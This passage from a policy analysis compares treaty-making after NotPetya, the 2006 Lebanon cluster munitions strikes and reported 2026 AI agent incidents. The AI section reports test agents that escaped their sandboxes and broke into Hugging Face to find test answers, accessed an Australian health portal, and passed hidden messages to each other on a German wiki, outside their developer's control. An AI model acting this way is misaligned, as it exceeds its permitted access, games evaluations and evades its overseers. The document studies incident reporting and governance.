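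If the United States and Russia had both been parties to the convention when NotPetya struck, the United States could have asked for the extradition of the six Russians it charged. Russia could have refused because they were its citizens, but it would then have had to refer the case to its prosecutors. Those prosecutors would have had to decide whether to charge people for an operation that, according to the United States, their own government had ordered. Russia also does not regard the convention as covering conflict between states. It told the July session that the next step should be a separate treaty to prevent such conflicts and settle them peacefully.

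### Proposals for a treaty and an attribution body

Two proposals for restraining states were already public when NotPetya struck. One was Russia's convention on "international information security", first published in 2011. Western governments distrusted the term because it could cover what people say online as well as attacks on computers. In July 2026, China described an updated version of the convention as a very good basis for discussion. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from the Russian information security association NAIIS, calls progress towards binding obligations the mechanism's most important function.

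The other proposal came from Microsoft. In February 2017 its president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention", under which governments would promise not to attack companies or critical infrastructure, and would report flaws in software to its makers instead of saving them for later use. Smith also wanted an independent organization, which he compared to the IAEA, to investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible. In June 2017, RAND Corporation researchers commissioned by Microsoft suggested that such a body should have no government members.

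Governments did not open negotiations on either idea. In April 2018, Microsoft and more than 30 other technology companies instead promised not to help governments attack civilians. In November 2018, France launched the Paris Call, a non-binding declaration. Russia and China did not join, and the United States joined only in 2021.

The two parts of Microsoft's plan faced different obstacles. Intelligence agencies use unreported software flaws to spy, so a duty to report them all would have deprived the most capable states of valuable intelligence. Microsoft, whose products contain many such flaws, had an obvious interest in having them reported. An attribution body would have needed evidence from the same agencies, which rarely want to reveal how they got it. If the body had relied on private experts instead, an accused government could have dismissed its findings as the work of American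 companies.

Interest in attribution has outlasted Microsoft's plan. In July 2026 Cuba complained that there was no impartial multilateral mechanism to determine where an attack came from. Indonesia asked for objective technical standards, and Ukraine for more cooperation on attribution. Russia wanted a rule requiring states to provide evidence when they accuse others. Such a rule would make accusations harder to bring, whereas Ukraine wants attackers to face consequences.

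### Whether a responsible body would have made a difference

| Event | Result | Draft before the event | Adopted | In force | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Voluntary norms reaffirmed | Yes, the norms of 2015 | 2021 | Not applicable | No |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Permanent UN mechanism | None known | July 2025 | Not applicable; first met March 2026 | No |
| Cybercrime in general | UN Cybercrime Convention | Yes, a Council of Europe convention of 2001 | December 2024 | After 40 ratifications | Yes, for states that ratify |

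The lack of a responsible body delayed the response. Twenty-five days after Chernobyl, the IAEA's Board called in experts to draft treaties, but the General Assembly took almost 18 months after NotPetya to restart its talks. Governments then kept arguing about which forum to use. In 2022 the Assembly passed two competing resolutions, one for a conference to set up a permanent programme and one for keeping all proposals inside the working group. EU Cyber Direct observes that delegations spent effort debating what would replace the working group when they could have worked on substantive issues.

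ICAO also offers a precedent for a standing organization limiting what armed forces may do. Its members adopted Article 3 bis, which bans attacks on civil aircraft in flight, only eight months after the Soviet attack of 1983. But air forces gained little from being free to shoot down airliners, and the country responsible for the 1983 attack was known. Governments, by contrast, routinely use cyber operations for espionage and in war, usually in secret.

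The main states' behaviour suggests that their interests were the larger obstacle. Britain told the July session that states have a right to use cyber capabilities within the limits of international law. Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* reports that a year earlier the United States, Canada and Australia had opposed wording on keeping information technology for "exclusively peaceful purposes". They argued that states already use it in armed conflicts and that humanitarian law should regulate this. Russia's support for a treaty is not good evidence that it would accept restraint, since Britain and the United States say it was behind the NotPetya attack in 2017.

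After the Montara oil spill, the country that suffered the damage asked for a treaty, and countries with oil industries resisted. After NotPetya, the leading advocate of a treaty was Russia, the state accused of the attack. Ukraine and the United States, which already consider attacks like NotPetya unlawful, opposed one. In their view, a new treaty could imply that the attack had been legal, and it would be as hard to enforce as the existing rules.

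The long history of the talks supports the same conclusion. By 2017 governments had been meeting at the UN for most of two decades and had Russia's draft to consider. They also had the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency older than the UN, whose members can write binding regulations. When those members revised the regulations in Dubai in 2012, 89 states signed the new text and 55 did not, partly because of disputes over network security and the internet. But governments adopted the Cybercrime Convention five years after authorizing work on it, without a specialized organization and despite heavy initial opposition. It mainly required them to pursue criminals and did not cover their own military and intelligence operations, much as the 1986 notification treaty did not cover nuclear weapons.

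A stronger organization might still have helped establish the facts. Investigators whom both sides trusted could have examined NotPetya within weeks, and an agreed finding would have made it harder for Russia to deny responsibility. But governments would have had to appoint those investigators and give them access to evidence, which the most capable states were reluctant to do. The new mechanism reflects the same reluctance. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* counts it as a success that the 2025 agreement avoided treaty negotiations. Members can reconsider the consensus rule at the mechanism's first review conference, due in 2030, but they can change it only by consensus.

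## Cluster munitions: a treaty made by leaving the standing forum

In November 2006, an older disarmament forum could not open negotiations on cluster munitions because it required consensus, which also limits the UN's new cybersecurity mechanism. Norway then invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and 107 of them adopted a binding ban 18 months later. This case is the hardest to reconcile with the claim about standing organizations, because the forum they left already had a mandate and experts.

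### The weapon and the war in Lebanon

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode when they land. These duds can lie in fields and gardens for years and go off when a farmer hits one or a child picks one up. A survivor quoted by Mines Action Canada (2026) says they still kill and maim people in Laos more than 50 years after the bombing stopped.

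Israel fired cluster munitions into southern Lebanon during its 34-day war with Hezbollah in July and August 2006. Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* reports that about 90 percent of the strikes came in the last three days, when a ceasefire was imminent. The UN's mine clearance centre estimated that artillery shells had carried 1.4 to 2.8 million submunitions and rockets almost 1.2 million more, for a total of up to 4 million, not counting bombs dropped by aircraft. Clearance experts estimated that many types failed to explode about 25 percent of the time on average. The UN estimated that hundreds of thousands of duds, possibly a million, remained.

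By August 2008 the duds had killed 20 people and maimed 194 others, according to UN News' *Two years on from war in Lebanon, progress on cluster munitions* (2008). Nearly a third of the civilian casualties recorded by January of that year were under 18. The duds contaminated about 40 square kilometres, roughly half of it farmland, and kept people from harvesting tobacco, olives and fruit. Israel maintained that it had aimed at legitimate military targets, and its military reached the same conclusion in an internal inquiry. Human Rights Watch investigated more than 40 towns and villages and concluded that the strikes had been indiscriminate.

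Far fewer people died than at Bhopal or on the Estonia, and the danger was already known. Human Rights Watch had called for a moratorium on cluster munitions in 1999. Belgium banned them in February 2006, and Norway suspended their use in June, a month before the war. The war gave momentum to a campaign that some governments already supported.

### Why the talks in Geneva failed

The existing forum was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties restrict particular weapons by adding protocols. The parties met regularly, with staff from the UN's disarmament department. Their group of government experts held three sessions in 2006, partly to study how better-designed submunitions could leave fewer duds. The review conference that opened in Geneva on 7 November could consider new protocols on any conventional weapon the treaty did not yet cover, so cluster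 munitions raised no dispute about the mandate like the one that delayed Indonesia's proposal on oil rigs.

The CCW had also produced binding rules before. In 2003 its parties adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war. It entered into force on 12 November 2006, during the review conference, according to UN Geneva (2006). The protocol deals mainly with clearing up after a war and does not ban any weapon. Even the American delegate acknowledged that it would not be enough to solve the problems cluster munitions cause.

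Ireland and five other countries proposed negotiating a binding agreement on cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch (2006) counted 30 countries in favour of negotiations and named eight that rejected the proposal: Australia, Britain, China, India, Japan, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. On the first day, the conference's president had affirmed that the parties had always worked by consensus and never taken a decision by vote, according to the United Nations' *Final Document*. The parties did not reach consensus on the proposal and agreed only to hold an expert meeting in 2007 on how existing law applied to such weapons. Lebanon attended as an observer because it had not joined the CCW.

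Opponents of leaving the forum had a serious argument. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting* (2008) reports the American delegate's view that only the CCW could bring producers and users together with defenders of humanitarian values. Australia's delegate would have liked a consensus to negotiate, despite her government's place on the Human Rights Watch list, but thought an agreement would do the most good only if it included the major producers and users.

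The consensus practice could also block measures these governments wanted. At the same conference, the parties failed after five years of work to agree on a protocol on anti-vehicle mines, which the United States had been one of the first to propose.

A different voting rule would probably not have saved the cluster munitions proposal that week. Seventy-six parties attended, so a two-thirds majority would have required 51 votes if all had voted, and only 30 had declared their support. But under a voting rule, supporters could have returned a year later with more votes, whereas under consensus one government could keep blocking the proposal no matter how many others supported it.

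A majority vote would not have bound the United States or Russia either, since a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. They still had a reason to prevent such a vote, because a ban could make allies reluctant to store the weapons or to join operations in which other forces used them.

### From Oslo to Dublin

On 17 November, the last day of the review conference, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced a conference in Oslo. Forty-nine countries attended it in February 2007, and all but Japan, Poland and Romania approved the final declaration, according to Swissinfo. The Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Declaration* (2007) committed the other 46 to conclude a binding treaty by 2008 against cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". They included France and Germany, as well as Britain, which had opposed negotiations three months earlier.

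The organizers modeled their effort on the 1997 landmine ban, which Canada and other governments had negotiated outside the CCW without the United States, Russia or China. Some of the preparation had also been done in Geneva, where twenty-five governments had presented a joint declaration on cluster munitions at the review conference. The head of the Swiss delegation said the Oslo text was much like it. The CCW had at least given supporters a place to find each other and agree on a position.

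By the end of a meeting in Vienna in December 2007, 94 states had joined the process. The *Draft Rules of Procedure* (2008) of the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions reserved full participation in the final negotiations for states that had subscribed to a declaration made in Wellington in February 2008. Other invited states could attend only as observers, so governments that opposed a ban could not block it. The conference opened in Dublin on 19 May 2008 and adopted the convention on 30 May.

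The participants still had to decide which weapons caused unacceptable harm. They exempted munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy or deactivate itself if it fails. They also allowed parties to join military operations with countries outside the treaty, which mattered to America's NATO allies.

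The convention bans the use, development, production, stockpiling and transfer of all other cluster munitions. Parties have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear contaminated land, though they can ask for more time. Thirty ratifications were enough to bring the convention into force, on 1 August 2010. Unlike the plastic explosives convention, it did not require any of them to come from producers. The parties also chose a different voting rule. If they cannot agree at their meetings, they can settle matters of substance by a two-thirds vote, under rules published by UNODA.

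Talks in the CCW continued until November 2011, when another review conference failed to agree on a weaker protocol. The CCW decided by consensus, so supporters of the ban could also block a protocol, and by then many of the objections came from them. They did not want a second treaty to permit weapons that the first prohibited.

### The states that stayed outside

The Convention on Cluster Munitions had 112 parties in 2026, and another 12 countries had signed but not ratified it. Its *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) lists 18 countries outside the treaty that produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to. They include China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Turkey is also on the list but says it has stopped production.

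Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. In 2025 cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people worldwide, 927 of them in Ukraine. Iran, Myanmar and Thailand also used the weapon between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). None of these five users had joined the treaty.

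Many governments outside the treaty support it in ways that require little of them. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed its yearly resolution in favour of the convention by 138 votes to 2, with 35 abstentions. China and Thailand are among the non-parties that regularly vote for these resolutions, although China still produces cluster munitions and Thailand used them against Cambodia in 2025.

The convention has also lost a member. Lithuania was one of the 25 governments behind the declaration of November 2006. According to Humanity & Inclusion, it began to consider leaving after the United States started supplying cluster munitions to Ukraine. Its parliament voted in July 2024 to withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. No state had previously left a treaty banning a whole class of weapons. No other party to the convention had followed by September 2026, but Estonia, Finland,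 Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the landmine treaty. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2025), the campaign behind the ban, considers those departures an effect of Lithuania's earlier decision to leave the cluster munitions convention. All five countries border Russia, so the war in Ukraine is a more direct explanation.

### What the members gave up

The coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026* reports that 42 parties to the treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. That is about 45 times as many submunitions as the highest UN estimate for the number fired into Lebanon. The Monitor also reports no confirmed case of a state using, producing or transferring the weapon after joining. The coalition has an interest in showing success, but the convention's official review gives almost the same figures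 for stockpiles.

Downs and his co-authors' warning about undemanding treaties applies to many members. About 70 of the 112 parties had no stocks to destroy, so the most expensive obligation cost them nothing. Some of the others had begun retiring their least reliable models before the treaty. But Britain is hard to explain this way, because it opposed even opening negotiations in 2006, then joined the ban and destroyed its stocks.

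There is less evidence that the treaty has changed the behaviour of states outside it. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States.

### How far the case contradicts the claim

| Event | Result | Draft before the event | Adopted | In force | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
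| Lebanon war, July–August 2006 | CCW expert meeting on existing law | Not applicable | November 2006 | Not applicable | No |
| Lebanon war, July–August 2006 | Convention on Cluster Munitions | None known; Belgium had a national ban | May 2008 | August 2010 | Yes, for 112 parties in 2026 |

Governments adopted the convention 21 months after the ceasefire, the same time the ad hoc conference of 1914 took after the Titanic sank. The convention took less time than ICAO's treaty on plastic explosives, both to be adopted and to enter into force. Writing a treaty outside a standing organization therefore need not be slow, particularly if the organizers can leave out governments that would resist it.

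The ICAO Council, the IMO's safety committee and the World Health Assembly can all outvote a minority, but the CCW's parties gave every government a veto. The forum had become an obstacle for supporters of a ban because the main users of the weapon could decide whether talks began there. The claim about standing organizations must therefore consider how they make decisions as well as whether they exist.

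The organizers had more help than the delegates who met after the Titanic. They could draw on the earlier work in Geneva, and on UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross and campaigners who had studied the weapon in several wars. These organizations provided much of the expertise that a secretariat would normally supply, and none of them could veto the result.

The American and Australian objection still matters, because a weak rule that binds the main users can protect more people than a strict one that doesn't bind them. If the CCW had required that no more than 1 percent of submunitions fail, and Israel had met that standard in Lebanon, 4 million submunitions would have left 40,000 duds, compared with a million at the 25 percent rate. A similar rule could have made a large difference in Ukraine if both sides had followed it. But Russia and the United States refused even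 to open negotiations in 2006, and the CCW had still not agreed on a weaker rule five years later, so the realistic alternative to the Oslo process was probably no new rule.

The governments behind the Stockholm Agreement could make ferry crossings between their own ports safer without anyone else's consent. The states that met in Oslo could give up their own cluster munitions and help clear contaminated land, but they could not stop Russia or Israel from firing more.

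## The AI incidents of 2026 and the forums that took them up

Artificial intelligence (AI) has no standing organization with the membership and powers of the IAEA or ICAO. In 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, broke into computer systems that their developers had not meant them to reach. Governments discussed the risks at the United Nations and at summits in Washington and Barbados, but by early December had adopted no binding international rule in response.

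### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them in isolated environments, with fewer safeguards than its public products. The models, running as agents, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and data, because they expected to find answers to the test there. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

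The harm was modest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material to a public page. Willing's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reported at the time that the two companies had found no evidence of tampering with public models or software supply chains.

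Hugging Face detected the break-in, reported it to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. Many experts assumed that a foreign government was probing the company's defences, according to *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the breach the next day and disclosed the link on 21 July.

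Attribution was much faster than after NotPetya because the company responsible investigated itself and admitted what it found. In Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Oxford AI safety researcher Philip Torr doubted that every company would have been so forthcoming.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. These detailed accounts appeared within seven weeks, whereas the Soviet Union took four months to disclose the full extent of Chernobyl. OpenAI acknowledged that in late May, about six weeks before the breach, one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, other companies and governments might have had several weeks' warning.

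According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's rival Anthropic reported four cases in which its own models had reached real outside systems during similar tests.

### What Australia learned, and when

On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed restricted as well as public files on a government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed the files in June, but OpenAI informed the government only on 10 September, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*. OpenAI said the exposed material consisted of aggregate data and file names, with no patient records. Albanese said he believed "at this stage" that the agent had not accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare,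 Albanese reveals* (2026). He warned that the incident might have affected other government systems, according to AAP's *‘Unacceptable’: OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website* (2026).

The government learned of an intrusion into its own systems from the company responsible, at least ten weeks after it happened. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). OpenAI said it had notified officials after discovering the activity (Compton, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, 2026), so part of the delay may have been the time it took to notice, which a strict reporting deadline would not have shortened.

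Few laws required AI companies to report such incidents. Bailey found that the July breach would not have triggered a report under the AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed allows five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

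However, Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the July breach was internal and not intended for release. A developer's duty to report a breach by its agent therefore depends on whether it has started selling the model, even when the target and the damage are the same.

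The European rules led to at least one report. For two months, OpenAI agents had used a dormant German wiki to pass messages to each other, leaving about 18,000 posts, until outside researchers found them. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when it had received the report. In August, the Commission had gained the power to fine developers such as OpenAI up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Outside Europe, according to PYMNTS, OpenAI could point to the industry's lack of an established standard for disclosing this kind of behaviour.

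### The UN's scientific panel and the Security Council

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2025. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as strictly scientific and "not policy-prescriptive". The panel can also publish short briefs on new developments. As the General Assembly opened in September, the panel released a brief on misaligned agents, which act against their developers' intentions. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how OpenAI's agents had left their test environments, coordinated with each other and broken into Hugging Face.

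The brief gave governments a common account of the facts from a source that belonged to neither OpenAI nor the United States. They had nothing comparable after NotPetya. But the panel could not propose a rule based on its findings, while the IAEA's secretariat had been able to give governments two draft treaties.

The Security Council took up the subject on 23 September. It was the only one of these forums that could have bound every UN member at once. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council required all states to criminalize the financing of terrorism. A resolution of that kind needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. France, which held the presidency, organized a ministerial briefing where members heard from experts and stated their positions but did not adopt a resolution.

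The Council heard from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. All four wanted better incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast, accurate systems to report and classify incidents, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other of threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, along with common tests for dangerous models and an agreement not to use AI to develop biological weapons. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of their agents' actions.

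The companies' support does not prove that they would accept demanding rules, since reporting an incident costs a company much less than delaying a product. Bengio told the Council that the companies were choosing to race to build more powerful systems and could slow down if they wanted to. A shared definition and a duty to warn would still have been a modest start, similar in scope to the notification treaty of 1986.

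Governments disagreed about whether to have international rules. France argued that AI fell within the Council's responsibility for security because it was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom and urged states to write rules together within the UN. Britain wanted a single set of global safety standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The day before, President Trump had said that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026).

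China, which has promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization, called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Its ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke of international solidarity and of giving equal weight to development and security, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report from China's official news agency. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls and said that any dialogue should take place between governments and by consensus. Because the United States and Russia both opposed international controls, France would have had little chance of passing a binding resolution even if it had drafted one.

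### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Two days later, on 25 September, the United States agreed to a narrower arrangement with China. At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

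Before the summit, American officials wanted American and Chinese AI companies to police themselves and share information that could stop AI-linked cyberattacks from spreading, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. Around the same time, the United States asked the G20, the group of the largest economies, not to write AI rules. China signed the resulting Carolina Principles. The two American positions are consistent, according to The Next Web, because a voluntary channel between two governments is not a set of rules.

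The public announcements left out most of the details such a channel would need to work. The Chinese statement was a page long and light on details, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither government specified which incidents would require a message, who would operate the channel or how soon one side had to inform the other. They scheduled another dialogue for November, but it is not clear whether that meeting settled any of these points.

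A more complete design was already available. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a permanent arrangement based partly on the two countries' existing military talks about encounters at sea. It would have four tasks:

- agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents
- exchange information routinely
- set procedures for notifying the other side of an incident
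- review incidents together afterwards

They argue that American and Chinese officials can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides. Their plan also includes technical officials and companies, which matters because companies usually have the information first.

Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory enters the records of a hospital in Shanghai. Before American officials can use a hotline between the two governments, the laboratory has to notice the intrusion and tell them, and they have to decide that it is serious enough to report. In the Australian case, at least ten weeks passed before any government was involved, so such a hotline could have gone unused the whole time.

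The channel would not have helped Australia or Germany, because neither is part of it. The Hugging Face breach might not have been covered by it either, because one American company's agents had attacked another American company.

### Bridgetown and the Manchester Compact

On 23 November, at the end of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. He wanted governments to develop it within a year, with independent oversight, and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

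The summit could issue only declarations. Its Bridgetown Call to Action urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also wanted regional pools of AI chips and an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. Many governments wanted a share of the technology as well as protection from it, just as developing countries in the pandemic negotiations would not separate warnings about new viruses from access to vaccines. The demand for a share gives more countries a reason to take part in an AI agreement, but it would also make the agreement harder to finish quickly.

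Guterres would need member states' agreement to open treaty negotiations. The last comparable effort, the Cybercrime Convention, took five years from authorization to adoption. A framework by November 2027 is more plausible if it is voluntary or covers only a narrow subject such as notification.

A week after the summit, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four "guardrails", which he hopes to turn into a Manchester Compact during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He said people should be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. He also said the public should benefit from AI and be protected from its misuse (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*,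 2026).

The proposal also had a domestic cause, a recent cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham thought the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. The government's planned cybersecurity law would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but ministers had promised only to review whether it should cover government services.

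The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, so it covers the governments with the most influence over advanced AI. But it has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and its leaders issue declarations by consensus. The Manchester Compact would therefore be soft law unless governments turned it into a treaty in another forum. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

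Britain's most useful contribution may be technical. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December. These could serve as a ready draft, as the IAEA's guidelines did in 1986. But experts from many countries had written those guidelines together, and a British draft would still have to win international support.

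### Five months after each accident

States adopted the Early Notification Convention 153 days after the Chernobyl explosion. By 5 December 2026, 147 days had passed since the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

| Step | After Chernobyl | After the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Public learns who is responsible | Day 2 | Day 10 |
| Draft that rival powers had worked on | Yes, from 1985 | None known |
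| Decision to negotiate | Day 25 | None by day 147 |
| Drafting group meets | Day 86 | None by day 147 |
| Adoption | Day 153 | None by day 147 |

Governments had no general duty to warn each other about nuclear accidents in 1986 or about AI incidents in 2026. They wrote a treaty in 1986 because they had no such duty, so its absence cannot explain why they did not write one in 2026.

The lack of a draft is a better explanation, although drafters could have borrowed deadlines from the European code of practice, questions from the Commission's reporting template and much of the structure of the 1986 convention. The hardest part would have been deciding what counts as an incident. Even for radiation, which can be measured, governments left the reporting threshold vague. The agents on the German wiki stole nothing and caused no measurable damage, but they had evaded their developer's control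 for two months, which many governments would want to know about.

Nobody set up a drafting group either, so governments had no text to vote on. No organization had the responsibility for AI that the IAEA had for nuclear accidents. The General Assembly could have created a committee, as it did for cybercrime, and its members were interested in AI. The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's September debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier. But France looked to the UN, the United States to a bilateral channel and Britain to the G20.

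### Harm, rivalry and American opposition

| Event | Result | Draft before the event | Adopted | In force | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent incidents, May–July 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | None known | Announced September 2026 | Not applicable | No |
| AI agent incidents, May–July 2026 | Bridgetown Call to Action | None known | November 2026 | Not applicable | No |
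| AI agent incidents, May–July 2026 | Manchester Compact | None known | Proposed for 2027 | Not applicable | Not as a G20 declaration |

The limited harm could by itself explain this record, whatever the organizations did. Governments have usually accepted new obligations only after a larger disaster. Three Mile Island and NotPetya were far more disruptive than these incidents, and neither led to a treaty. By that standard, the theft of some credentials and access to Australian health statistics would not normally lead to a binding rule. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot", and it matters mainly because of what more capable agents might do later.

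Rivalry between the great powers is less convincing as an explanation on its own, because the United States and the Soviet Union were also rivals in 1986, and the United States and China still announced their channel 76 days after the breach. Rivalry probably has more effect on what governments are willing to report. A full account of an incident could reveal what an unreleased model can do, and a similar security concern kept nuclear weapons accidents out of the binding part of the 1986 treaty.

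American opposition was the most direct obstacle. The United States had wanted a treaty on nuclear emergencies well before Chernobyl, but in 2026 it rejected global AI rules in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic, the laboratories behind the known incidents, are both American, so a duty to notify would at first fall mainly on the United States. This may change as Chinese models catch up and the United States has more reason to want warnings from China.

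The agreement with China suggests that the American government objects more to global institutions and limits on development than to exchanging warnings. It might therefore accept a short treaty that covers only notification, particularly since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for something similar. A standing organization could have tested this by presenting a draft to governments in the autumn.

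It could not have made the United States accept the text. If other countries had outvoted the United States, as ICAO's or the WHO's rules would allow, the US government could have opted out. Australia would then have had a treaty on AI incidents but would still have depended on OpenAI to tell it about the June incident.

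## What an international AI organization would have to supply

In other fields, organizations helped governments make binding rules sooner when the organizations had a mandate for the problem, the right members, experts with draft rules, and a procedure for making those rules binding. Several international bodies now deal with AI, and each has some but not all of these features.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

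On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). It was not a response to the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the breach only five days after the signing.

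*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the organization's founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Chinese state television reported that eight more governments, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of July. By November the organization had 38 founding members.

The United States and its main allies are not members of WAICO. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. WAICO therefore includes only one of the two states that matter most, whereas the IAEA had both superpowers as members when the Chernobyl reactor exploded.

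The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua, and China was the first country to do so. Three days later, its foreign ministry was still describing the organization as being set up.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through WAICO's founding text article by article. WAICO will have a Council of all its members and a secretariat. The Council must try to reach consensus. If it fails, it can decide by two thirds of the members present and voting, provided that two thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 votes would carry a decision. (Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough with 29 members, but it would take 14 if everyone at the smallest permitted meeting voted.) No government has a veto, unlike in the UN's cybersecurity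 mechanism, where every government has one.

It is much less clear what the Council's decisions could require. WAICO's functions cover only civilian AI and include training, matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, and coordinating governance rules and technical standards. Magliveras thinks the organization might produce legally binding principles without a new treaty, but none of the functions he lists would let it impose obligations. Chinese officials have also reassured governments that joining will not unnecessarily limit their AI development, according to Xinhua. They say the organization's priority will be to help developing countries use the technology.

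In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), experts disagree about how important the organization (WAICO) is. Veronika Blablová sees it mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 expects China to use it to spread its own approach to AI governance, through training and technical standards as much as through formal rules. The two views are compatible, because officials who train together on Chinese systems may later support Chinese standards in other forums.

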